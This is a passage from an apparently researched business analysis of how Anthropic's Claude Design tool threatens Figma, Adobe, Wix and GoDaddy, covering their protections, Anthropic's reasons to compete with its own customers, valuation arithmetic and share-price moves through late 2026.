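Simultaneous editing is Figma's best-known strength. Anthropic admits that its own version is unreliable, so a team of designers who share a file all day has a good reason to stay with Figma. But the unreliability is an engineering problem that a well-funded competitor can solve. Simultaneous editing also does little to keep people who work alone, who are the most likely to try Claude first.

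A company's design system may tie it more strongly to Figma, because teams spend years building one there. Figma argues that it is becoming the system of record for design, the place where the official version is kept. However, Claude can read a company's existing code and design files and assemble a design system from them. In one of Figma's own success stories, a designer at Clay, a software company, used an agent connection to pull all the parts of an old interface out of the code and into Figma, which she said saved countless hours. Similar technology can help a customer move its design system out of Figma. The design system protects Figma least where developers already treat the code, rather than the Figma files, as the official version.

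File formats and professional training mostly protect Adobe. A magazine that sends Photoshop and InDesign files to its printers and freelancers can't change programs on its own, because everyone it works with would need to open the new files. Its staff have also spent years learning the programs. The Craft suite's difficulties suggest that copying these programs well enough for such customers is still hard. But training doesn't protect Adobe among people who never learned its programs, and Photoshop's many features give someone who wants a flyer this afternoon a reason to use something else.

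Wix and GoDaddy are partly protected because a site, once designed, still needs hosting, security, domain renewals and payment processing. Klotz's point that most of the cost comes after development applies here, and a florist who takes orders online could lose many of them if the site fails before Valentine's Day. But customers can buy hosting from many companies, and if one uses Claude to produce the pages and a cheap host to serve them, Wix loses the whole subscription. Wix and GoDaddy are less likely to lose a shop with orders, bookings and customer records than a restaurant that needs only a menu and a map.

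Security and purchasing rules slow down any new supplier. Figma has passed several independent security audits, and in early 2025 it received FedRAMP authorization, which lets American federal agencies use a cloud service. The rules are also a serious obstacle for companies that want to build their own software. In EY's survey, executives named unapproved software, regulatory compliance and security among the main barriers to doing so. But the rules protect established suppliers much less against Anthropic, because many large companies have already approved Claude for other work. To try Claude Design, those companies may only need an administrator to leave it switched on.

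### Which company has the most to lose

These differences give each company its own weak point:

| Company | Revenue most at risk | Most likely cause | Best protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figma | Seats for product managers, marketers and developers | Work starts in Claude, and fewer people need seats | Designers who edit together |
| Adobe | Adobe Express and light users of the main programs | Bundled AI tools; fewer designers in the longer run | Professional features, files and training |
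| Wix | New, simple websites | Customers make sites with AI and host them elsewhere | Online shops and bookings |
| GoDaddy | Its website builder | Customers make sites with AI | Domain names |

Figma has the most to lose because nearly all of its revenue comes from the kind of work Claude Design does, and because it depends on selling seats. It also has several ways to respond. In a customer like the one in the mixed example, designers' seats bring in most of the money, and designers have the best reasons to stay. A fall in the number of designers would hurt Figma more than a large loss of occasional users, but there is less evidence that such a fall has begun.

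Wix probably comes second. A small business that hasn't built a site can choose an AI tool without moving anything, so Wix would first see the effect in new customers. Its existing shops would be slower to leave. Wix can also add AI to its own builder, as Figma and Adobe have done with their products. A customer who can describe a site to Wix's builder and get a good one doesn't need Claude.

Adobe is exposed in several areas, but only slightly in each. It would lose revenue if companies employed fewer designers, and bundled tools make Adobe Express harder to sell. But Claude Design does not replace Adobe's video, PDF or marketing software. A freelancer who cancels Photoshop hurts Adobe much less than a product team that stops buying new seats hurts Figma.

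GoDaddy has the least to lose from the tool because it also sells domain names. If AI makes websites easier to create, more people will create them, and each site with its own address needs a domain name. The extra domain sales could make up for some or all of the lost sales of GoDaddy's website builder. Its exposure to the tool therefore doesn't easily explain the unusually large fall in its shares on 14 April.

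## Why would Anthropic compete with companies that buy its models?

When Figma uses Claude to answer a request, Anthropic receives a small part of what Figma's customer pays. With its own design tool, Anthropic keeps the customer and the whole payment. It could risk offending Figma because Figma's purchases were a tiny part of its revenue. Figma had more to lose, since it was paying a competitor for AI that the competitor could use more cheaply itself. But Figma could buy from other labs or run its own model, and by autumn 2026 it was using its own model more, though neither company had ended the relationship.

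### From partner to competitor

When Anthropic hired Mike Krieger, a co-founder of Instagram, as chief product officer in May 2024, it said the hire came "as we work to expand our suite of enterprise applications" (Anthropic, 2024). So nearly two years before Claude Design, Anthropic had told the public that it meant to sell businesses applications as well as models.

Figma was one of the companies building on those models. Figma Make ran on Claude when Figma introduced it in May 2025. Shopifreaks' *Anthropic CPO Mike Krieger resigned from Figma’s board* (2026) describes Figma as a close partner that had built Claude into its products as an assistant for designers. This suited both companies because Figma did not have to train a large model, and Anthropic earned money whenever a Figma user asked for something.

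Krieger joined Figma's board less than a year before April 2026. A director helps oversee a company and normally sees its plans and finances before the public does. Krieger brought Figma experience in the AI industry, but he also worked for a supplier that planned to sell applications.

In February 2026, Figma added a feature called Code to Canvas, which turns an interface built with Claude Code into a design that people can edit in Figma. This gave Figma a role in projects that began in Claude. Claude Design, which came out two months later, passed designs straight to Claude Code, so those projects no longer had to go through Figma.

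Krieger left Figma's board on 14 April, the day The Information reported on the tool. According to Figma's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), he told the company that day that he was resigning with immediate effect. Figma disclosed the resignation on 15 April, when it filed the report with the US securities regulator.

He may have resigned before the article about the competing tool appeared, since the filing gives a date but no time, though Shopifreaks' headline says he resigned "after reports" of the tool. Either way, the launch was only three days away, and he could hardly have stayed on as a director once his employer was openly selling a rival product. American antitrust law also generally bars people from serving as a director or officer of two competing companies at once, unless the overlap in sales is small.

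Figma said the resignation was not due to any disagreement over its "operations, policies, or practices". This wording is common in such filings and doesn't rule out a conflict of interest, because Krieger could have agreed with everything Figma did and still worked for a competitor. The filing does not mention Anthropic or the design tool. Anthropic must have been developing Claude Design while he was a director, but there is no public evidence that he passed on anything he learned at Figma. Figma's shares rose the day the filing came out.

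### What a lab gains from its own applications

Suppose a designer on a $90-a-month seat makes 40 requests a month to Figma's assistant. Each request sends 20,000 tokens to Claude, mostly a description of the existing design, and gets 5,000 back. At Opus 4.7's list price, each request costs 22.5 cents, or $9 for the month. Figma pays Anthropic that $9 and keeps $81 for its other costs and profit.

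Figma's accounts suggest that the real split was at least as favourable to Figma. Its gross margin was about 86% at the end of 2025, so it spent about 14 cents per dollar of revenue on serving customers, including ordinary hosting. All its AI suppliers together therefore received less than 14 cents per dollar for customers' requests.

Figma also controls the relationship with the customer. It sets the price per seat and chooses which model to use. If Google offers a cheaper model that is just as good, Figma can switch, and the designer may not notice. Someone who opens Claude Design has chosen Claude, and Anthropic sets the price.

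Anthropic's own experience must have made applications look attractive. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, credits Claude Code and Cowork with the growth in Anthropic's quarterly revenue from $376 million in early 2025 to $11.6 billion by the second quarter of 2026. The public revenue figures don't settle whether Parekh is right. Kedrosky (2026), in *Post-Noise Notes on the Anthropic S-1*, reports that about 80% of revenue in the first half of 2026 came from customers who paid by usage, and treats this as sales of model access. But Anthropic also charges business customers by usage for its own applications, so the 80% includes some application revenue as well as sales to companies like Figma.

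Selling another application to an existing customer is also cheap. *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026) reports that half of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, were paying Anthropic $100,000 a year. Their third-quarter payments were less than 0.1% of their total expenses. Anthropic could sell a design tool to these existing customers, who could afford to spend more.

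### What Anthropic's valuation requires

Anthropic raised money in May 2026 at a valuation of $965 billion, when its annualized revenue was just above $47 billion. In *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?*, Peterson (2026) estimated the revenue that would justify that valuation.

The calculation assumes that revenue grows at a constant rate for ten years. The cash margin, the share of revenue left after operating costs, taxes and investment, rises steadily from −10% to a mature level. After the tenth year, cash flow grows by 2% a year forever. Peterson then discounts each year's cash at the return investors require and looks for the growth rate at which the total equals $965 billion. The revenue Anthropic would need in year ten depends heavily on two of the assumptions:

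| Return investors require | Mature cash margin of 25% | Mature cash margin of 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 15% a year | $1,469 billion | $879 billion |
| 10% a year | $638 billion | $386 billion |

Revenue would have to grow by 41% a year to reach the highest figure and by 23% a year to reach the lowest. Most of the value would come from cash generated after year ten. In the $1,469 billion case, Anthropic would have $367 billion of free cash in year ten. The cash from all later years would be worth 367 × 1.02 / (0.15 − 0.02), or about $2.9 trillion, at that point. Discounted over ten years at 15%, that is about $712 billion today, or 74% of the valuation.

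Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, an annual rate of about $67 billion. It would need nearly six times that annual rate in the easiest case and 22 times in the hardest. The target has also risen since May. Parekh reports that in October some investors were discussing a valuation of $1.5 trillion to $1.7 trillion. Required revenue rises roughly in line with the valuation, so a $1.5 trillion valuation would require about $600 billion to $2.3 trillion a year.

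Peterson's study finds that selling access to models could bring in this much under demanding assumptions, so it does not show that Anthropic must replace software companies. Its definition of access already includes subscriptions, business seats and the tools people pay for through them, such as Claude Design. The extra sources of income Peterson considers include advertising, royalties on new drugs and stakes in other businesses.

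The study's stronger support for a move into applications comes from what it implies about market share. Peterson imagines that customers worldwide spend $5 trillion on AI software and services in 2036. To justify their valuations, OpenAI and Anthropic together would need about 56% of that in the hardest case and about 15% in the easiest. Figma pays all its suppliers less than 14% of its revenue. If most of the $5 trillion went through companies like Figma, the labs could not quite reach even 15% by supplying models, and would have to sell directly to many of the final customers.

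The $5 trillion is an assumption, however, and with $10 trillion the required shares fall by half. Figma may be a poor guide to other software companies, since a coding tool that runs on AI all day probably passes on much more. Peterson warns that labs that do more of the work for customers may receive a larger share of the spending but keep less of it as cash.

Design software is too small a market to make much difference to Anthropic by itself. Adobe's entire revenue in its 2025 financial year was about 6% of the $386 billion Anthropic would need in the easiest case. A design tool makes financial sense as one of many applications, or as a reason for customers to keep their Claude subscriptions.

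Anthropic's new shareholders can't order it into more markets on their own. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its listing, a company of the co-founders holds 50.1% of the votes on most matters. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so it must weigh shareholders' financial interests against its public purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects.

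Anthropic's computing bills are a more direct pressure to compete. Fried quotes the investor Tomasz Tunguz, who puts the company's computing commitments at $637 billion, while Parekh counts about $800 billion. Many of the contracts require minimum payments however much capacity Anthropic uses. The company needs revenue from that capacity, and an application people use every day is one way to get it.

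### Buying from a competitor

Part of Figma's problem is that it charges a set price per seat but pays for tokens each time it sends a user's request to Claude. If a user asks for a settings page, dislikes the result and asks for another version, Figma pays twice, and the price of the seat stays the same. At list price, 100 requests a month of the size above cost $22.50. That is a quarter of the price of a $90 seat and more than the $16 that a small team pays for a designer's seat.

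Anthropic can do the same work for less because it doesn't pay its own list price. Parekh reports that in the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent 48 cents on computing and infrastructure for each dollar of revenue, down from $2.51 in early 2025. If that average held for design requests, the work that costs Figma $22.50 would cost Anthropic about $10.80. Anthropic could then sell a design tool at a price that would leave Figma with a loss, which competition lawyers call a margin squeeze. The real gap could be smaller, because the average covers all of Anthropic's business and large customers may get discounts. Nothing suggests that Anthropic set its prices to hurt Figma.

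Anthropic also decides when the price changes. Opus 4.7 uses up to 35% more tokens for the same text, so switching to it could raise the $22.50 to as much as $30.38. Figma could keep using the older model, but it would then be competing against Claude Design with outdated AI.

Over a longer period, model prices may move in Figma's favour. Kedrosky expects the labs to become much less able to charge a premium for their latest models as the models become more alike. Figma's cost per request would then fall, though its users might then make more requests.

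Access to new models is harder to plan around. Anthropic's own teams can design a product around a model before other companies can buy it, and Claude Design came out one day after Opus 4.7. Anthropic can also withhold a model, as it did with Mythos. It gave security as the reason, but withholding a model for commercial reasons would affect Figma in the same way. So far the advantage looks modest, because Claude Design ran on Opus 4.7, which Anthropic also sold to other companies. Anthropic had earlier access to the model but not exclusive use of it.

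Anthropic has a similar problem with its own suppliers. It rents computing capacity from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which all sell competing AI services. Nearly half of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came through their online marketplaces, according to Fried. Peterson reports that fees took about 16% of such sales in 2025. Anthropic has still grown very fast, so depending on a competitor doesn't necessarily ruin a company. But Kedrosky thinks the dependence worries Anthropic, and rightly, because Microsoft regularly held back competitors that relied on Windows.

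### What holds Anthropic back

Losing Figma as a customer would hardly hurt Anthropic. Figma had revenue of about $1 billion in 2025 and spent about 14 cents of each dollar on serving customers, so it paid at most about $150 million to all the suppliers it needed to do that. That is less than 1% of Anthropic's revenue for the first half of 2026.

A larger customer that saw what happened to Figma could hurt Anthropic more by leaving. Anthropic's five largest customers brought in about 25% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, Fried reports. Each brought in an average of about $1.7 billion over that period, more than Figma's annual revenue. Many of Anthropic's customers pay by usage and have made no commitment for future years, so they can move their requests to another lab without breaking a contract. A company that fears Anthropic will enter its market next has a reason to test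 the alternatives early. This should make Anthropic more careful about competing with its biggest customers than with a company of Figma's size.

Companies that buy Anthropic's models have good alternatives. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, judges that Anthropic struggled against OpenAI in the third quarter, partly because people disliked several of its models, including Opus 4.7. Anthropic's revenue still rose 45% in three months, but it had more than doubled in the quarter before. If Figma switched to OpenAI or Google, however, it might still be paying a competitor. Google already offers a design tool, Stitch, and OpenAI has the same reasons as Anthropic to sell applications.

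Open-weight models, which companies can download and run themselves, would free them more completely from relying on a supplier that competes with them. Peterson points out that running these models still takes computing infrastructure and that good private data remains hard to get. Developers may also stop releasing open-weight models if they catch up with the leading labs.

Anthropic's computing capacity also limits it. When capacity is short, a subscriber who makes slides within a flat monthly allowance uses chips that could have served someone paying by the token. Anthropic was still adding capacity in late 2026, and its payments to SpaceX for computing were due to reach $3.1 billion a month. But most of its computing commitments are fixed and idle chips earn nothing, so once the capacity is there, Anthropic would have more reason to offer applications if demand from other companies slowed.

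Anthropic has enough money to compete with its customers. Dina (2026) reports in *Anthropic shares fall over 10% as its total raise hits $119.5bn* that the company and its selling co-founders raised $119.5 billion around the November listing, and Anthropic already had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June.

Skilled people's attention is scarcer. By Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, automated AI research is the core of Anthropic's business plan, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails at this. Features for professional designers, such as a better layers panel, are therefore unlikely to be a high priority. Months after its launch, Claude Design still lacked features that professional teams rely on, which fits this reading.

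### How the design and website companies responded

Figma tried to reduce its dependence without giving up Claude. By November, its in-house model was doing twice its earlier share of the AI work. If such a model handled half of the 100 monthly requests at a quarter of the cost, Figma's bill for that designer would drop from $22.50 to about $14, and Anthropic would receive half as much as before. Figma could keep the expensive models for requests that need them and negotiate with any lab from a stronger position. The savings have to cover the cost of developing and running the model, which is easier for a company with millions of users than for a startup.

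Figma's AI credits pass the cost of heavy use on to the customer, but they also give customers a reason to compare Figma with Claude. A product manager who has used up Figma's credits may still have some allowance left in a Claude subscription.

Figma also kept its connections to Claude open so that it could at least receive work that started there. Claude Design could send its work directly to Adobe, Wix and Canva, but not to Figma. The available evidence doesn't show which company decided that.

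Adobe was in a better position to cooperate. It had Firefly, so it did not need Anthropic for one of the main things its customers wanted from AI, and linking its products to Claude was less risky. Adobe gains if someone begins a flyer in Claude and then pays Adobe to finish it, but loses if Claude's version is good enough to print.

When Claude Design launched, Canva, a private company that sells simple design software, was the only outside design service users could export their work to. Canva's product is closer to Claude Design than most of Adobe's are, which makes its choice to partner more surprising. But refusing would not have stopped the launch, and a rival might have taken its place. As a partner, Canva could reach people who wanted to edit Claude's designs by hand. It risks coming to rely on Anthropic for new users, and Anthropic can add editing tools or send those users elsewhere.

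Wix both cooperated and competed with Anthropic. In 2025 it bought Base44, a startup whose software builds apps from written descriptions, which gave it a product for customers who would rather describe what they want than work from a template. Its link with Claude Design carries fairly little risk for Wix as long as customers pay Wix to run their sites. If Anthropic began offering hosting and payments too, Wix would be in much the same position as Figma.

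## What loss of future profit does a fall of a few percent imply?

A small change in expectations could explain the falls of about 2% to 6% reported for 14 April. For a company with steady growth, investors would only have to lower their forecast of permanent growth by 0.1 to 0.4 percentage points. A fall of the same size would also follow if they added 4 to 12 percentage points to the probability of an event that would halve the company's value. A share price can't show which of these changed, or whether investors wanted a higher return for the same risk.

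### How much of a company's value lies in distant years

Present value is what a future payment is worth today. Investors calculate it with a discount rate, the yearly return they require for waiting and for the risk that the money never comes. To value a company, they discount the cash flow of every future year, meaning the money left for the owners after costs and investment, and add up the results. If cash flow grows at the same rate forever, the sum simplifies to

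value = next year's cash flow ÷ (discount rate − growth rate)

The formula works only if the discount rate is higher than the growth rate, because otherwise the sum is infinite.

A company that is expected to generate $6 million in cash next year, growing 4% a year, is worth $6 million ÷ (0.10 − 0.04), or $100 million, at a discount rate of 10%. Next year's $6 million is worth $5.45 million today, and each later year's cash flow is worth 1.04/1.10, or 94.5%, as much as the one before. Cash flows more than ten years away therefore make up (1.04/1.10)¹⁰, or about 57%, of the company's value. Analysts who forecast the first ten years individually call the value of the remaining years the terminal value. In the hardest case of Peterson's calculation for Anthropic, terminal value was 74% of the total.

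A 6% fall takes $6 million off this company's value. If the company earned nothing next year and then carried on as before, its value should fall by only 5.5%. So investors who sell on news like the report of 14 April are probably thinking about many years of profit rather than the next few quarters.

### Lower growth or higher risk

The first possibility is that investors expect slower growth. If next year's cash flow and the discount rate stay the same, a value of $98 million implies permanent growth of 3.88% instead of 4%, and a value of $94 million implies 3.62%. After a 2% fall, investors would expect cash flow to be about 1% lower in year ten and 3% lower in year 30. After a 6% fall, they would expect it to be about 3% lower in year ten and 10% lower in year 30.

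A slowdown that ends after ten years has to be sharper to have the same effect. Growth would have to slow to about 3.7% a year for those ten years to explain a 2% fall, or to 3.1% to explain a 6% fall.

Alternatively, investors may expect the same growth as before unless AI displaces the company, and now think displacement more likely. Then

price = value without displacement × (1 − probability of displacement × share of value lost)

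If displacement would halve the company's value, each extra percentage point in the probability of displacement takes half a percent off the price. A 2% fall means the probability rose by 4 points, say from zero to 4%, and a 6% fall means it rose by 12. The company in the example would lose half its value even if it did business as usual for about twelve years before its profits stopped for good.

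Both readings depend on assumptions that nobody can check:

| Assumption | 2% fall | 6% fall |
|---|---|---|
| Lower growth, 8% discount rate | 4% becomes 3.92% | 4% becomes 3.74% |
| Lower growth, 10% discount rate | 4% becomes 3.88% | 4% becomes 3.62% |
| Lower growth, 12% discount rate | 4% becomes 3.84% | 4% becomes 3.49% |
| Displacement would cost a quarter of the value | 8 points more likely | 24 points more likely |
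| Displacement would cost half the value | 4 points more likely | 12 points more likely |
| Displacement would cost all the value | 2 points more likely | 6 points more likely |

The discount rate determines how much of the value comes from distant cash flows. At 8%, cash flows more than ten years away account for 69% of the value, and at 12% only 48%. *The Validity of Company Valuation Using Discounted Cash Flow Methods* (2010) warns that nobody can estimate the discount rate or permanent growth to within a few hundredths of a point, and treats the resulting share price as guidance only. The smallest growth cut in the table, 0.08 points, is hardly bigger than those few hundredths.

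These probabilities are also calculated from a starting risk of zero, although by April investors plainly already saw some risk of displacement. If they already put the chance at 30%, the price was already 15% lower than it would have been with no risk, and a further 2% fall would imply a rise of only 3.4 percentage points in that chance.

The size of the report's effect is uncertain too. Adobe did about 3 points worse on 14 April than expected given the S&P 500's movement, which would mean a 6-point rise in the probability of losing half its value. But because Adobe's share price varies from day to day anyway, the report's effect could be anywhere between −7 and +1 points, and the change in probability anywhere from a rise of 14 points to a fall of 2.

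### Why Figma is more sensitive than Adobe

A young company earns little now compared with what investors expect later. If its cash flow grows 25% a year until year ten and 4% a year after that, then at a 10% discount rate 74% of its value comes from after year ten, compared with 57% for the steady company. Lowering expected growth in the first ten years from 25% to about 24.4% is enough to reduce its share price by 4%. With growth of 20%, which is still very fast, the company is worth 28% less.

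According to teiss, the investment bank Goldman Sachs calculated that cutting assumed long-term growth by one percentage point would lower the combined value of S&P 500 companies by about 15%. High-growth companies would lose about 29% and low-growth companies about 10%. The constant-growth formula gives a similar overall figure, 14%, for a cut from 4% to 3%.

By these estimates, Figma's 4.0% fall on 14 April corresponds to a cut of about 0.14 percentage points in forecast growth. Adobe's 1.9% fall corresponds to a cut of 0.13 points if it is as sensitive as the average large company, and 0.19 points if it behaves like a low-growth company. Investors may therefore have lowered their growth forecasts for the two companies by about the same amount, even though Figma's shares fell about twice as far.

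Tunguz (2026) found that shares in software companies growing by more than 20% a year had risen since the start of 2026, while shares in slower ones, including Adobe, had fallen. This is consistent with the arithmetic, which shows how much value a company loses if its growth falls by a point, not how likely that fall is. Investors may have taken fast growth as a sign that AI was helping a company. But Figma's shares had fallen 49% by 17 April and Adobe's 30%, so fast growth gave Figma little protection once investors began to doubt that it would last.

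### Why good results may not help

For the steady company above, one quarter's cash flow is worth about 1.4% of the share price. If that cash flow is 10% higher than expected and investors learn nothing from it about later years, the shares should rise by only 0.14%, too little to notice.

Results usually move shares by much more than that because investors treat them as evidence about the future. They are weak evidence about displacement, because a company's results might look the same for years whether or not it would later lose its customers. The Economist's *Why software stocks like Salesforce, Workday, SAP and ServiceNow are getting pummelled* gives an example from January, when ServiceNow's shares fell 13% although its revenue had grown faster than analysts expected. SAP's fell 15% after it forecast a "slight deceleration" in its cloud business.

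Companies don't tell investors much about the distant years either. Goldman Sachs found that on recent earnings calls, only 5% of S&P 500 companies discussed financial measures more than five years ahead.

In a March report on software and AI, Goldman Sachs (2026) concluded that near-term earnings would often be "insufficient to disprove long-term downside risk". Its strategist Ben Snider compared software with American newspapers, whose shares fell by around 95% on average over five years in the 2000s. They stopped falling only shortly before earnings forecasts stabilized. The comparison is alarming because the pessimists were right about newspapers. Snider's other example is tobacco, whose shares lost more than half their value in 1997 and 1998 because of lawsuits, then recovered once a settlement made the costs clearer.

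Gabriela Borges, who covers software companies for the same bank, thought good results could still change investors' minds. "The numbers need to contradict the narrative," she said. When the interviewer objected that good numbers might only postpone the problem, Borges answered that a company also had to show that its success came from something competitors couldn't easily copy. Figma would need to show that customers with full access to Claude Design still renewed their seats.

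### Adobe's shrinking multiple

Investors often compare companies by the price-to-earnings ratio, or multiple, which is the share price divided by the past year's earnings per share. Since

share price = earnings per share × multiple

a share can lose value while profits grow, if the multiple shrinks faster. This has happened to Adobe, according to figures from FullRatio (2026):

| | Share price | Earnings per share | Multiple |
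|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | $612.47 | $11.87 | 51.6 |
| November 2025 | $320.13 | $16.73 | 19.1 |
| 29 September 2026 | $233.17 | $17.94 | 13.0 |

Adobe's earnings per share rose 51% over the whole period, while its share price fell 62%. Some of the rise in earnings per share may come from buybacks, which divide the same profit among fewer shares.

If all of Adobe's earnings were cash for its owners and the discount rate were 10%, a multiple of 51.6 would imply permanent growth of 7.9% a year, and a multiple of 13.0 would imply 2.1%. Using free cash flow instead of accounting earnings implies slower growth. According to YCharts' *Adobe, Inc. (ADBE)* (2026), the shares traded on 23 February at 14.8 times earnings, which implies growth of 3.0%, and 10.8 times free cash flow, which implies 0.7%.

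Most of the decline in Adobe's multiple came before Anthropic sold anything that resembled a design tool. The multiple had fallen from 51.6 to 19.1 by November 2025, two months before Cowork launched. On 14 April it fell from about 14.0 to 13.7.

Share prices can also rise while profits fall. Between November 2012 and November 2014, when Adobe was replacing one-off software sales with subscriptions, its earnings per share fell from $1.66 to $0.53 while its shares rose from $34.61 to $73.68, according to Macrotrends' *Adobe PE Ratio 2012-2026* (2026). Its price-to-earnings ratio rose from 21 to 139. Investors ignored the falling profits because they expected subscriptions to earn more later, and they were right.

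### Prices that move for other reasons

These calculations assume that every fall reflects a change in profit forecasts, which may not be true. The formula uses only the gap between the discount rate and the growth rate, so a 2% fall could equally mean that investors raised the return they require from 10% to 10.12%. A 6% fall could mean that they raised it to 10.38%. Investors might require a higher return because they have become more nervous, even if their opinion of Adobe or Figma hasn't changed.

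Such changes matter a great deal for the market as a whole. Li and Wang (2023), in *Valuation Duration of the Stock Market*, found that the next year's dividends accounted for only 0.57% of the American market's value at the peak of the technology bubble, but more than 2.2% at the height of the financial crisis. They attribute a shift of value towards distant years to lower discount rates rather than to good news about growth, because investors know little about cash flows more than a year ahead.

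General nervousness is a poor explanation for the fall on 14 April, since the market rose that day. Investors would have had to become more nervous about software in particular. Some evidence suggests that they demand extra return for AI risks. *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (2026) sorted 7,787 Wall Street Journal articles into types of AI risk and found that shares exposed to at least one type carried a higher expected return. But its category for economic harm combines job losses with inequality and environmental damage, so the study doesn't show whether fear of displacement has the same effect.

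Some investors also sell because they have to. A fund that needs to reduce its risk quickly may sell everything in proportion, whatever it thinks of each company. Dubach cites a JPMorgan analyst who described this in February, when computer programs were selling whole baskets of software shares. The price also moves further than the news justifies when many funds hold the same position, known as a crowded trade, and exit it together.

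By May, though, funds seemed to be selling software shares because they preferred others, mainly chipmakers. Fortune (2026) reported that hedge funds and mutual funds had both cut their software holdings, including Microsoft, while their overall exposure to shares was near a record, so they were not short of money or desperate to cut risk.

The technology analyst Benedict Evans describes a less rational pattern in *15 February 2026* (Evans, 2026). He recalls that during the dot-com crash a bad story could take 10% or 15% off a group of shares, and a version of the same story would do it again six weeks later. He concludes that "something can be in the price more than once". If investors in April were reacting again to what they had already feared in February, the size of the fall hardly reflects any forecast of future profit.

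### Whether the two fears contradict each other

In a note on 3 February, Vivek Arya's team at Bank of America argued that the fears behind the February selloff were inconsistent. Investors feared both poor returns on AI data centres and AI good enough to make existing software obsolete, but "both outcomes cannot occur at once," the team wrote, as quoted by Lichtenberg (2026) in *The tech stock free fall doesn’t make any sense, BofA says*. Dubach later repeated this argument. The note was mainly a defence of chip shares, which had fallen along with software.

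Arya is right about the extreme versions, since a technology that hardly anyone uses can't replace Adobe. But a useful technology can still be a bad investment for the companies that build it. In *Up the Stack*, Narayanan and Kapur found that the builders in earlier infrastructure industries rarely kept the value they created. During the telecom boom of the late 1990s, capacity grew 186,000-fold in seven years, prices collapsed and about $2 trillion of market value disappeared. The internet companies that used the cheap capacity did very well.

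AI could go the same way if several labs sell similar models and competition pushes prices down to the cost of running them. Cheap models would then hurt the labs and data-centre owners and make it easier for newcomers to compete with Figma. Customers would be the main winners, a possibility that Dennis Lynch of Morgan Stanley's Counterpoint Global raised in Morningstar's *What Top Investors Think of the US Software Apocalypse* (2026).

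The amounts of money involved are also consistent with both fears. Dubach puts the planned 2026 investment of Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle at nearly $700 billion, while Rick Sherlund, an adviser interviewed by Goldman Sachs, puts the whole SaaS market at about $400 billion a year. Even if all SaaS revenue went to AI, a year of it would not cover that investment. Covering it would also take income from elsewhere, for instance from doing work that companies now pay employees to do.

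Investors don't even have to believe that both things will happen. Suppose there are three possible futures, and a chip share and a software share are worth these amounts in each:

| Future | Chip share | Software share | Chance before | Chance after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI disappoints | $40 | $100 | 15% | 25% |
| AI helps both industries | $100 | $100 | 70% | 50% |
| AI replaces much software | $130 | $50 | 15% | 25% |

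When the two extreme futures become more likely, the chip share falls from $95.50 to $92.50 and the software share falls from $92.50 to $87.50, even though the futures that hurt them cannot both happen. Lichtenberg makes this point without the numbers, describing the selloff as a repricing of risk under uncertainty.

The example works only because the chip share has more to lose than to gain, which is plausible for shares whose prices already assume years of rapid growth. The example also depends on news that makes both extremes more likely. A capable legal plugin should have made it less likely that AI would disappoint, so Arya had good reason to find the fall in chip shares on 3 February strange. His team also argued that shortages of power, land and data-centre buildings would prevent the kind of overbuilding that ruined the telecom companies.

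This offers little comfort to Figma shareholders. If investors were inconsistent, either chip shares or software shares were too cheap, and Arya's argument doesn't show that it was software.

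## How have the companies' sales and share prices developed since?

Figma's revenue grew 48% in the quarter Claude Design came out and 43% in the next one, but on 4 December its shares were still 4% below their 14 April close. Adobe's revenue was also growing in June. Its shares ended October 6% above their 14 April close, after much larger swings in both directions. Neither company's results show customers leaving in large numbers. But Figma's billings slowed in the second quarter, and by autumn it was adding large customers more slowly. Competition from AI tools would probably affect both figures early, although the end of a price rise explains at least part of the slowdown.

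### Share prices since April

| Close | Figma | Adobe |
|---|---|---|
| 13 April | $19.17 | $240.11 |
| 14 April, the report | $18.41 | $235.66 |
| 17 April, the launch | $18.90 | about $244.50 |
| Early summer | about $21.30 (26 May) | $218.80 (11 June) |
| 30 October | about $21.70 | $250.23 |

The approximate Figma prices for May and October are calculated from the percentage changes in Equibles' *FIG · Figma, Inc* (2026). Figma's shares rose about 18% between the day of the report and the end of October, then lost all of that gain in November. Earnings Feed's *FIG* (2026) lists a close of $17.70 on 4 December, 53% below the price at the start of the year.

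The wider market does not explain most of the fall in Figma's shares. From late May to mid-November, they lost 9.0%, while a fund that tracks the S&P 500 lost 1.4%, according to Equibles. By mid-November, Figma was down 48% since New Year, compared with 19% for Salesforce and 8% for Shopify, two other software companies. Most of that gap opened before the report, since Figma's shares had already lost about half their value by 14 April.

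### Figma's sales

Figma (2026) reported its first-quarter results on 14 May. Revenue was $333.4 million, 46% more than a year earlier. The quarter ended on 31 March, before anyone outside Anthropic could use Claude Design, so these sales are no evidence of the tool's effect. Figma's forecasts are more informative because it made them four weeks after the launch. It expected second-quarter revenue of $348 million to $350 million and raised its forecast for the year by $55 million. The shares gained 12% in after-hours trading, according to Zacks' *Figma Stock Rises 12% as Q1 Earnings & Revenues Surpass Estimates* (2026).

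Second-quarter revenue turned out to be $370.1 million, as Figma (2026) announced on 5 August, so the quarter of the launch was the fastest-growing of the last four:

| | Q4 2025 | Q1 2026 | Q2 2026 | Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue, $ million | 303.8 | 333.4 | 370.1 | 391.4 |
| Growth on a year earlier | 40% | 46% | 48% | 43% |
| Growth on the previous quarter | 10.8% | 9.8% | 11.0% | 5.8% |
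| Growth in customers paying over $10,000 a year | 32% | 37% | 34% | 28% |
| Growth in customers paying over $100,000 a year | 46% | 48% | 46% | 36% |

Third-quarter revenue growth looks strong measured from a year earlier but much weaker measured from the previous quarter. Revenue rose 5.8% from the previous quarter, compared with 9.8% in the same three months of 2025. Four quarters of 5.8% growth would compound to about 25% a year.

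AI competition may have slowed Figma's growth, but two other factors would have slowed it anyway. Figma began enforcing limits on AI credits on 18 March, so the second quarter was the first full one in which heavy users had to pay extra. That raised revenue to a new level, a one-time jump that the third quarter could not repeat. Figma had also raised prices in March 2025. Customers on annual contracts moved to the higher prices as they renewed over the following year, which added to growth until about spring 2026. Praveer Melwani, Figma's finance chief, told analysts in May that last year's "pricing tailwinds" were starting to wane.

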